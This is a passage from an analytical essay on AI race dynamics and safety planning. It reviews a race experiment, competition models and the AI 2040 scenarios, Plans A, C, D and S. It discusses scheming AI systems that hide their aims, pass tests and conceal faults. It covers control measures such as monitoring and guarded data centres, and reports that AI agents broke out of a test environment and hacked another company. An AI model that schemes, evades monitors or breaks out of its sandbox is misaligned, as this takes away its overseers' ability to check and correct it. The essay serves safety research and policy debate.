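These models assume that racers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simulated race. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them to play two companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, while the opponent earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each.

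A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10% chance of keeping anything.

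The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% version than in the 60% version, but participants chose it about 56% of the time in both. The researchers also expected a separate gambling task to predict which participants would take risks in the race, but it didn't.

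They added the 10% version later, and there the figure was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation above the other two versions. Even this difference is uncertain, because they ran the versions at different times and with different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the pairing of players.

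Fernández Domingos and Han chose the analyses behind the other findings after seeing these results. The clearest of these findings is that players copied their opponents. In the most detailed regression, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In another regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were more reckless than others from the start.

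The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely significant, and not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

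Very little of this carries over directly to companies or states. The participants played for about 20 minutes against one opponent for a few pounds, with no board, regulator or customers to answer to. Their risky choices endangered only their own winnings, but people worry about an AI race because one developer's system could harm everybody. The players also earned more per round when both were reckless than when both were careful. Nobody in the game could adopt a safety method, so the game can't show directly whether racers would use one.

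It gives some indirect evidence on risk compensation. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had a setback risk of about 51% in the 90% version, 33% in the 60% version and 6% in the 10% version. The last figure would have been nearly 6% even if players had chosen Unsafe no more often than in the 90% version, so their extra risk-taking offset very little of the added safety. People who respond to their opponent more than to the size of the danger may not take many more risks when the danger shrinks. Companies that commission risk assessments might respond more strongly to a drop in danger.

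### How much of the race comes from the prize

Developers race for at least two reasons. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of leading the market, and if its haste causes a catastrophe, everyone else bears much of the loss. Gan calls these the contest and the hazard externality and tries to measure how much each contributes. Gan's model has three equal AI companies and covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

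Most of the starting numbers are judgements or assumptions. Gan takes the 18-month period and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. The comparison case is a common rule under which all three companies use the share that is best for them jointly.

| Situation | Computing power for capabilities | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
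| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The risk is 69 points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first cuts the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the difference. Removing the externality first cuts it by 42 points, leaving only 39% of the difference for the contest. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds will go faster for the same prize than one that counts all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

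These percentages are weak evidence of how hard real companies are racing, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the three companies would spend 50% on capabilities. The common rule is also unrealistically strict, because it stretches the period to 69 months with almost no capability research. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most twelve months, the risk falls only to 47%.

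If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their pace unchanged, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the companies respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the probability falls only to 66%. Their response cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to about a third when the improvement is larger. Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If all three companies have to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they raise capability research to the remaining 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule, the risk is 4%.

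Even after the companies offset part of it, the 25% improvement cuts the risk in the race by 9 percentage points. Under the common rule it cuts the risk by only 0.9 points, because the risk is already low and the success curve is nearly flat there. This supports Analyst 1's view that research does most of its good in a race. But the model assumes that every company does safety research and benefits from the results, so it leaves out the problem of getting a racing company to accept a burdensome method.

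### What racing developers will adopt

We can use Gan's payoffs to estimate how good a slow method has to be to be worth using. Each company keeps a business worth B if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. With equal arrival times, each company has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it expects 2B. If one company uses the six-month training method and arrives six months after the others, its chance of the prize falls from 33% to 24%. Together with the wait, this lowers its expected payoff by about 15%.

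The company will therefore use the method only if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 18% in relative terms, from 25% to 29.4%. Each company contributes a third of the danger, so a method that just met this test would raise the chance to about 41% if all three used it. A slightly less effective method would raise it to close to 40% if all three used it, but none of them would. Under an enforced rule that delayed all three equally, no company would fall behind the others, so they would accept the method even if it raised the chance from 25% to only 25.4%. A race therefore prevents the use of methods that fall between these two thresholds.

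A method that causes very little delay is much easier to spread. If it delayed a company by one week instead of six months, the company would use it even if it only raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 25.2%. Greenblatt and Larsen's imagined company could share such a method without a treaty, although competitors would have to know about it, be able to apply it to their own systems and believe that it worked.

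Competition can also help, because customers often want safety, whereas the models above mostly treat it as something that slows a developer down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The same should hold for an AI system that runs a company's accounts or has access to its servers. If a method makes such a system follow instructions more reliably, the extra sales may pay for the delay, and even a developer who has never thought about catastrophe has a reason to adopt it.

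How much competition rewards safety work depends on whether customers can see the difference. They will notice an AI system that deletes the wrong files. They are much less likely to notice one that behaves well in ordinary use but would act against its developers if it had the chance, and they have little reason to pay extra to protect people who aren't customers. Competition therefore rewards safety work most when the dangerous fault also causes everyday failures. The use of a method that deals only with rare or hidden faults depends on the developer's own concern about catastrophe, and a developer who thinks there is no such risk will refuse even a one-week delay.

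## Which safety work still pays in a race

A company that refuses a six-month delay may still accept a one-week delay, and a few of its staff may care a great deal about using that week well. The case for planning for a race depends on small opportunities like these. The chance of success must be high enough for modest improvements to raise it, but the race doesn't have to be safe.

The *AI 2040* team's estimates of that chance differ, but none is near zero. According to Hamamoto, they put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan D, the open race, at between 10% (Kokotajlo) and 55% (Greenblatt). Research that adds 0.1 to the log-odds would raise the chance by about 0.9 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimate and 2.5 on Greenblatt's. Analyst 2, who started from 1%, expected a gain of only 0.1 points. Greenblatt concluded in his 2025 post that safety efforts should focus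 mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

### The argument that luck could be enough

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover would be above 10% even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky's argument has two steps. First, AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, in which case companies could get by with known measures, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others and deliberately provoking bad behaviour in tests. Second, aligned systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use them to find a cheap alignment method for stronger AI, prove the danger to governments, or close the security holes that a rogue system would need. He thinks any one of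 these uses might be enough.

He considers three objections and thinks each is probably wrong. AI might quickly surpass human ability, before anyone has used human-level systems for safety work. Human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions. Or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. The objections are stronger together than separately. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them meant failure, the chance of success would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Those odds are far from safe, but they are high enough on the success curve for extra work to matter.

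Some of Karnofsky's reasons are weaker now than when he gave them. In early 2023, developers trained their best models mostly to predict text and used very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Karnofsky thought this was favourable, because a system can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving the people who judge its results, but he guessed that things would get worse. Greenblatt and Larsen now plan for a future in which AI designs are moving strongly in a direction that makes scheming more likely, where a system hides its real aims and behaves well until it no longer has to. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Both 80,000 Hours and Kokotajlo discuss the incident as a real case of lost control. Karnofsky's lucky outcome is still possible, but these developments make it less likely that alignment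 will turn out to be easy.

His follow-up, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, has more recommendations: alignment research, common standards with monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security. *The Checklist* (2024), by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, lists what a single developer would have to achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Such plans need a careful company near the front of the race, and Plan C assumes there is one.

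### How a careful leader would spend its lead

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C is more specific about timing, though they call it a very rough draft. Another writer's distillation is easier to follow, but that writer supplied the structure and had to guess at some of the reasoning.

The responsible company in the roadmap is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The plan also fits a US government that regulates its own companies as strictly as it can without losing to China and is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

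The company goes through four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. It lasts until AI speeds up the labour of AI research more than threefold, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to speed up safety work very much.
2. In the second phase, AI systems are capable enough for scheming to be dangerous and useful enough to do much of the safety research. The company limits and monitors what untrusted systems can do, while getting as much good research out of them as possible.
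3. The company then stops making its AI more capable in general and spends most of its lead on safety.
4. The last phase begins with the handoff, the point at which people leave the further development and safety of AI mainly to AI systems. The company keeps some of its lead so that these systems don't have to rush.

By default, the pause starts when the company's AI is just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, provided it is also aligned. The company waits that long because it can get more safety research done in a month when better AI systems are doing the work. One rough estimate in the roadmap is that if AI multiplies the labour in AI research by x, it speeds up safety research by x to the power of 0.6, since safety research is harder to check. At x = 3, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, so a three-month pause produces as much of it as nearly six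 months at the old pace. At x = 15, it goes about five times as fast, and the same pause produces as much as about 15 months would.

These gains last only as long as people can check what the AI systems produce. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck around the handoff level, so they usually wouldn't go further before pausing. Waiting also makes sense only if the risk before the pause is fairly low. If the company can't safely contain its systems that long, it has a reason to stop earlier, although Greenblatt and Larsen think it should usually accept some extra risk early on to have more time before the handoff.

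Poor security can also change the timing. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, an American slowdown slows them too, and the US keeps almost all of its lead. The company could then go more slowly from the start, at whatever pace China would manage by itself.

Much of the research before the handoff is about whether the company can trust its own tests. A scheming system would try to pass them, so researchers need similar systems to study. They can look for systems that have started to scheme, perhaps in training designed to encourage it, or train a system to imitate a schemer. They can also study looser analogies, such as an AI that expresses conservative political views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. This AI isn't plotting, but its behaviour depends on who it thinks the user is. The roadmap's low-confidence estimates assign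 half of this research's expected value to systems that scheme without direct instruction, a third to loose analogies and a sixth to trained imitations.

If the company can rule out scheming, the remaining work is closer to ordinary engineering. Researchers write tests of how the AI behaves on the tasks it will have after the handoff. They train it on some of these tests and hold out the others to check that it hasn't just learned to pass the ones it trained on.

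### Why Plan C may fail all the same

*AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". According to Hamamoto, the team's reason is that a few months is too little time for safety staff who are too few, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. The roadmap's two authors differ by about 50 points on the chance of a misaligned takeover under this plan. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%, Lifland and their co-author Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%.

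Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he is pessimistic because failures can stay hidden until it is too late. Engineers usually improve a product by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but a misaligned AI that understands its situation could conceal the fault, so they wouldn't know to fix it. He expects alignment to take more than a year and isn't sure that even a decade would be enough.

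In *AI 2040*'s short story of Plan C, the leading company reluctantly pauses. Then its competitors catch up and China closes in, and the companies tell the president they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. AI systems go back to building better AI systems. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to get the timing wrong, probably by making their AI too capable too quickly and keeping people nominally in charge after they no longer understand what is going on. The handoff to AI then happens without anyone deciding on it or checking that the AI is ready.

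Even after a well-planned handoff, the AI systems still have the difficult job of making each new generation at least as trustworthy as the last while either staying ahead of less careful rivals or finding a way to hold them back. That requires good judgement on questions whose answers are hard to check. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agrees that making AI competent enough at philosophy to do this may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

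If alignment looks too hard, the company has few alternatives. It could stop, let a rival overtake it and put everything into safety research that the rival might use. This would show governments that the company is serious about its warnings, but the rival might not apply the research properly, and chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. The company could also pursue whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer so that people can work at the speed of AI. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years of massive effort even with powerful AI to help, which makes it almost hopeless under Plan C.

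### When the safety staff cannot slow the company

Under Plan D, nobody in charge is willing to give up the lead. Lifland estimates a 25% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D and 40% under Plan C. Yet he estimates that Plan C adds only about five weeks between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over. Plan C+, with domestic regulation, adds nearly five more months but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by only five more percentage points. The estimates are rough, but extra time alone can hardly explain this pattern. A company willing to give up any of its lead probably also listens to its safety staff and gives them more resources.

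The resources available for safety work under Plan D depend on whose version we use. In Lifland's, developers devote at least 1% of their resources to safety, or about 200 researcher-years and the output of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. In *Ten people on the inside*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Shlegeris considers a careless company where only about ten people take the danger seriously. Over a one-year race to superintelligence, they could supply about ten researcher-years, a twentieth of Lifland's total. Shlegeris calls this "a scary scenario that's worth planning for".

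A safety team of ten can't decide when the company pauses. If the company keeps training more capable systems instead of stopping at a safer level, the team may have to do its most important research on AI that is stronger than it would like. Greenblatt advises such a team to use its small share of computing power to have the company's AI do safety research, and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Permission matters as much as computing power. A measure that needs the chief executive's approval and delays a release will probably go unused, while one that an engineer can add to an existing training run in an afternoon has a fair chance of being adopted.

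The team can also prepare for the company's leadership to change its mind. People once argued that OpenAI's alignment staff had little influence over the company's speed or direction, but could work out how to automate alignment research. If an alarming incident then changed the company's culture, the company could do a great deal of alignment work quickly. Even a sympathetic account called this a bad plan that might be relatively good in a bleak situation. The plan fails if no such incident happens, or if one happens too late for the leadership to act.

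### What a short deadline does to the value of research

The two plans favour much the same kinds of work, with Plan D the stricter of the two about cost.

| Work | Value in a race | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a low safety tax | Higher | A company can use them without falling behind |
| Tests and equipment ready in advance | Higher | A pause of a few months is too short to start from nothing |
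| Getting AI to do good safety research | Higher | It multiplies whatever time is left |
| Methods that rivals can copy | Higher | A rival may build the most dangerous system |
| Protecting models from theft | Higher | A thief can wipe out the lead |
| Theory that needs many years | Lower | It arrives after the decisions |
| Near-certain guarantees of safety | Lower | Developers will go ahead without them |
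| Defences for society, such as biodefence | Somewhat lower | A handoff to much stronger AI follows soon anyway |

Greenblatt and Larsen expect building the test systems to be a substantial part of the difficulty, perhaps most of it. If a set of tests takes four months to build and two months to use, a company with a three-month pause can finish only if it does at least three months of the work before the pause starts. Researchers can begin this preparation today, using current models, without anyone agreeing to slow down.

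Some methods fit into a race because they use time a developer would spend anyway. Anthropic describes one on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the likely cause, return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it using what they have learned. This needs no treaty or long pause, but each retry takes time, and a company under pressure may stop looking after the first clean audit.

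AI systems can help with safety research, but they tend to be worst at work that is hard to check, which includes much of the theory and strategy that safety depends on. Researchers could train and test them on problems whose answers can be checked later. For example, they might ask an AI to design a rocket without trial runs and then see whether it flies, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible now. An AI that gets better at such problems could do better safety research. It could also speed up AI development in general, so a team that publishes its training method may shorten the time it hoped to have for safety work.

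Whether theory is too slow depends on the deadline. A three-year project that starts at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2029. In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan D, AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence follows a year later, so the results would arrive just in time. But Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the project would end. A theorist who shares his view should look for partial results that are useful on their own, or leave notes clear enough for AI systems to continue the work. Researchers can also use unfinished theory to test an AI's ability to do theoretical safety research, by keeping a result unpublished so the AI can't have read it and seeing whether the AI rediscovers it.

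### Whether this work makes a reckless race look acceptable

Helping a company in the AI race is controversial. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* notes that its readers often seem to assume that even careful AI projects do more harm than good. One worry is that a company's tests and safety team will reassure executives or governments who might otherwise stop it.

One alignment researcher came to share part of this worry after giving a talk on a plan for a racing developer. The plan left a 10 to 20% chance of AI takeover, which the researcher later called objectively unacceptable. It had seemed low only because more pessimistic colleagues expected a higher chance. The researcher still defended the work as part of a division of labour, in which technical researchers help developers make the best of whatever situation they are in and other people try to prevent the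 worst situations.

That division works only if the technical research doesn't make the other people's job harder. Suppose a method adds two percentage points to the chance of success in a race, but might also persuade a company to follow Plan D instead of Plan C, which by Lifland's estimates would lower the chance by 15 points. The method does more harm than good if the probability of persuading the company is above about 13%. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 72% under Plan A, so persuading governments to accept an open race instead of a deal would lower it by 47 points. In that case, a probability of about 4% is enough to cancel the benefit.

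For ten people inside a company that will race regardless of what they do, these probabilities are close to zero, and refusing to help would achieve nothing. The probabilities are much higher for a well-known researcher whose results governments will read while deciding whether to negotiate. A safety method can therefore be worth installing quietly even if it would be a bad basis for claiming publicly that the problem is under control.

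Greenblatt and Larsen advise a company that catches its AI scheming to tell the public, keep records that sceptical outsiders can check, and use the evidence to push for Plan A. But they think governments may remain unconvinced, so the company also has to be ready to keep using systems that are probably scheming. A critic would say this is how safety work ends up serving a reckless course. The reply is that a company that never looked for scheming would use the same systems without knowing it, and would have no evidence to show anyone.

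Some methods are less likely to give false reassurance because they can reveal problems. If a model keeps failing Anthropic's audits in the same way, the procedure requires the developers to change their plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. That explanation could help people outside the company argue for a slowdown, if the company shares it with them.

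## What a coordinated slowdown does for safety research

An enforced agreement between governments would give safety researchers more time and let regulators require every developer to use the methods that work. Developers could share what they learned without helping a rival overtake them, and all of them could stop if the evidence pointed to danger. In a race, a careful company can do these things only while it is ahead.

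In the race example, a safety method had an 18% chance of affecting the outcome. Suppose that under an agreement, researchers have a 90% chance of finishing the method in time and regulators then have a 90% chance of requiring it. It no longer matters which developer builds the decisive system, so the chance rises to 81%.

Analyst 1 puts success at 30% in a race and 90% under coordination, and would then expect the method to do about twice as much good in the coordinated world as in the race. Analyst 2 puts success at 1% and 50%, and would expect it to do over 100 times as much. Both still have to multiply these estimates by the probability of each world. If coordination has a 15% chance, Analyst 1 would expect about three times as much value from the race as from the coordinated world after this weighting.

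### Plan A, year by year

*AI 2040* describes such an agreement, Plan A, in detail. The AI Futures Project keeps revising the scenario, and the details below mostly follow Hamamoto's account of the text as it stood on 4 October 2026.

In 2029 the US president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both governments worry about losing control of AI. China is also behind, so it would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level, and it fears what the United States might do with superintelligence.

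The deal is crude at first but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Nobody may start a new training run, but companies can keep running existing models. The two governments fit data centres with devices that show whether anyone is using the chips for training. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined, and the members form a body called the Consortium.

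Development resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Buy Time: developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be highly confident of safety.
- Total Research Transparency: developers make almost all AI research public, but what customers do with the models stays private.
- Diffuse AI Broadly: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Reversibility: progress comes mainly from larger training runs, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

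The limits on AI capabilities then change as follows.

| Period | What developers may build | What safety researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new training | Study existing models and write the first rules |
| 2030 to 2035 | More capable AI, up to the level of top human experts | Test each generation before the next |
| 2035 to 2040 | No further increase in capabilities | Use expert-level AI to work on alignment |
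| From 2040 | A gradual approach to superintelligence | Hand over more of the work to AI they have come to trust |

At first, safety during the 2035 pause depends on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. According to *Introducing Plan A*, developers keep the systems in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Meanwhile, researchers try to make the systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Control-based safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system can't escape or cause a catastrophe, begin to reach their limits during the pause, so alignment has to replace control before 2040.

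Safety researchers also have far more resources. In Lifland's comparison, Plan A provides a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in Plan D, the open race. The computing power available is equivalent to running 100 billion H100 chips for a year, compared with 500,000 in Plan D.

### Why superintelligence comes in 2040

Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement, or in early 2031, according to the more detailed timeline for Plan D. In that race, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in less than a year. Under Plan A, AI doesn't reach expert level until 2035, and developers then wait five years. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

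Alexander gives four reasons in *Introducing Plan A* for not waiting much longer:

- The deal may fall apart. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Someone may be training dangerous AI on hidden chips.
- Better chips and algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous AI on the hardware of a university laboratory, which inspectors could not track.
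- Advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and a long delay leaves people exposed to them.

The first two reasons suggest finishing within a decade or two, and the last allows somewhat longer, but the exact year matters less. In a reply to a sceptical reader, the AI Futures Project says that if alignment takes more than a couple of years at expert level, much the same scenario would follow over a longer period. Alexander would let AI systems delay superintelligence until 2100 if they said they needed the time, provided people had already confirmed that those systems were aligned and given them control of the most dangerous weapons. He thinks a delay would carry much less risk once both conditions were met.

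The authors don't expect even this plan to be safe. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, and Lifland gives only a 42% chance of a great future. A researcher planning for this world should therefore not assume that more time alone will solve alignment.

### What inspectors might miss

The deal gives researchers a decade only if nobody can secretly build superintelligence first. The Consortium starts by accounting for companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips. Within a year, it accounts for every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100 equivalents.

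About 1% of chip sales still can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records or the chips are out of use. Satellite images later reveal data centres containing about half of these chips. For the rest, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Alexander puts the share of untracked chips slightly higher, at 1.5%.

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% of the computing power that open research had before the deal. One reader calculated from the branch that the project would reach superintelligence around 2044. The scenario puts the project's chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win below 10%.

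That estimate doesn't settle whether China would cheat. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that slowing the United States could benefit China even if the secret project never succeeds. Secret researchers would also gain from published algorithms, although the Consortium tries to limit this by making progress depend on larger training runs.

### Shared findings and compulsory methods

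Under Plan A, researchers in San Francisco could use a safety method the day it was published in Beijing. Outside experts could check whether a company was applying the method properly and look for hidden loyalties the company had trained into its AI. As *Total research transparency would be nice* explains, each country could take time over safety without worrying that the other was neglecting it to get ahead.

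Publishing safety research also means publishing ideas that make AI more capable. The scenario accepts some of this, in the hope that companies will invest less in new algorithms when competitors can copy them. It expects alignment research to produce some more powerful algorithms anyway. A reader objects that the freedom to publish could attract more researchers to the field. According to this reader, Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

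Another reader would restrict important results to researchers with security clearance. That could slow AI down and keep dangerous methods from the public, but only the Chinese and American governments would have access to those methods. Each could then secretly use an efficient algorithm without the other being sure whether it was doing so. Secrecy would also make it harder for independent experts to question a safety case.

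Making a method compulsory is harder than publishing it. One sceptic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about new training data. Academics suspect the data has made the company's AI smarter, but the usual tests don't show an improvement. The American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it talks to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest scheming is increasing, and the president has to decide whether to confront other governments over a disputed measurement. The sceptic doubts that such a regulatory system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

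The plan also lacks a clear procedure for resolving the dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that countries ban a training practice when a majority thinks it unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. A sound result might therefore not become a rule if a powerful country's companies disliked it.

In the example at the start of this section, regulators had a 90% chance of making the method compulsory. If that chance were only 50%, the method's chance of affecting the outcome would fall from 81% to 45%. Analyst 1 would then expect it to do barely more good in the coordinated world than in a race, even before allowing for how unlikely coordination is. An agreement helps most with methods whose use and benefits inspectors can measure. If experts have to argue about whether a developer has applied a method properly, the developer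 can avoid it much more easily.

### Plan S and what happens if the treaty collapses

Under Plan S, the indefinite halt, governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, and can use them about twice as much as before, because the chips companies once used for training are now available to run them. By the end of 2030, the Consortium covers 99% of AI computing power and all advanced chip production. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. Some projects continue secretly, but progress is at least ten times slower than before.

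*AI 2040* suggests that Plan S might be better than Plan A because it is simpler, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. The main concern it raises is that Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed.

If the treaty failed under Plan A, researchers would have years of experience with more capable models, but many companies would also know how to build them. By 2034 the world would have 60 billion H100 equivalents, about 300 times as many as in early 2029. If the treaty failed under Plan S, developers would restart from older models with fewer chips, but safety researchers would have learned less.

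Plan A includes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are within reach of the other's military. If the deal fails and one country tries to seize the other's chips, the owner destroys them. This could prevent a race from restarting with 60 billion chips, but only if the owners act in time. One critic worries that a secret, more advanced AI could help someone move a few percent of the chips out of reach and use them to direct robots and drones.

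The same critic proposes a stronger version of Plan S, in which governments also destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The critic thinks rebuilding everything would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive the treaty. The authors reply that this is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret project a much larger advantage in a world with few other chips. The critic thinks other countries would probably discover such a project and bomb it. The rebuilding time is also uncertain. Another reader cites a Reuters report that a Chinese team has already completed a prototype of the machine that is hardest to replace.

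Much depends on how long the treaty lasts. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the Plan A agreement has, by its authors' estimate, about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.3% a year, which would give an agreement a 49% chance of lasting 11 years and a 14% chance of lasting 30.

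Suppose Plan A needs 11 years and Plan S needs 30. With invented chances of success, they compare as follows.

| | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Success if Plan A lasts 11 years | 90% | 50% |
| Success if Plan A collapses | 30% | 15% |
| Success if Plan S lasts 30 years | 95% | 95% |
| Success if Plan S collapses | 20% | 10% |
| Overall success under Plan A | 59% | 32% |
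| Overall success under Plan S | 31% | 22% |
| Yearly risk of collapse at which Plan S would match Plan A | 2.1% | 4.4% |

If the two treaties are equally fragile, Plan A does better in both columns. For Plan S to do better, its yearly risk of collapse must be less than about a third of Plan A's in the first column, or about two-thirds in the second. A treaty might well last longer if its parties have already destroyed their chip factories. So someone who thinks alignment is very hard and that a shutdown would be unusually durable can reasonably prefer Plan S.

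### The four scenarios of Barnett and Scher

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, also favour a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate four kinds of risk in each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
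| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means harmful values or institutions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship. The ratings are the team's judgements and don't include probabilities.

In the first scenario, countries build an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development. They later use it to impose a Halt, which lasts until researchers have good reason to believe development can resume without risking catastrophe. The Halt could last decades. Barnett and Scher admit that the plan is difficult to carry out, delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

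They find the other three scenarios unacceptable for different reasons:

- In the US National Project, the US government races to control AI worldwide. It has to stay ahead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its advantage into lasting dominance and prevent a power grab. If it had an independent 80% chance of managing each of these seven tasks, it would have only a 21% chance of managing them all.
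- In the Light-Touch scenario, companies continue to develop AI with little regulation. Barnett and Scher don't expect this to last, because governments will intervene as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies. Until then, companies may release models that help people make biological weapons, which are easier to use than to defend against.
- In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back because rivals might attack their AI projects. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival states to see and damage it. Better security or smaller AI projects could upset this balance, and an attack could start a war.

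Plan A isn't one of the four scenarios. It includes something like an Off Switch, but uses it to control the pace of development after an initial pause in training. Plan A estimates that a 19 to 30% risk of a misaligned takeover would remain, so it would not meet Barnett and Scher's condition for ending a Halt.

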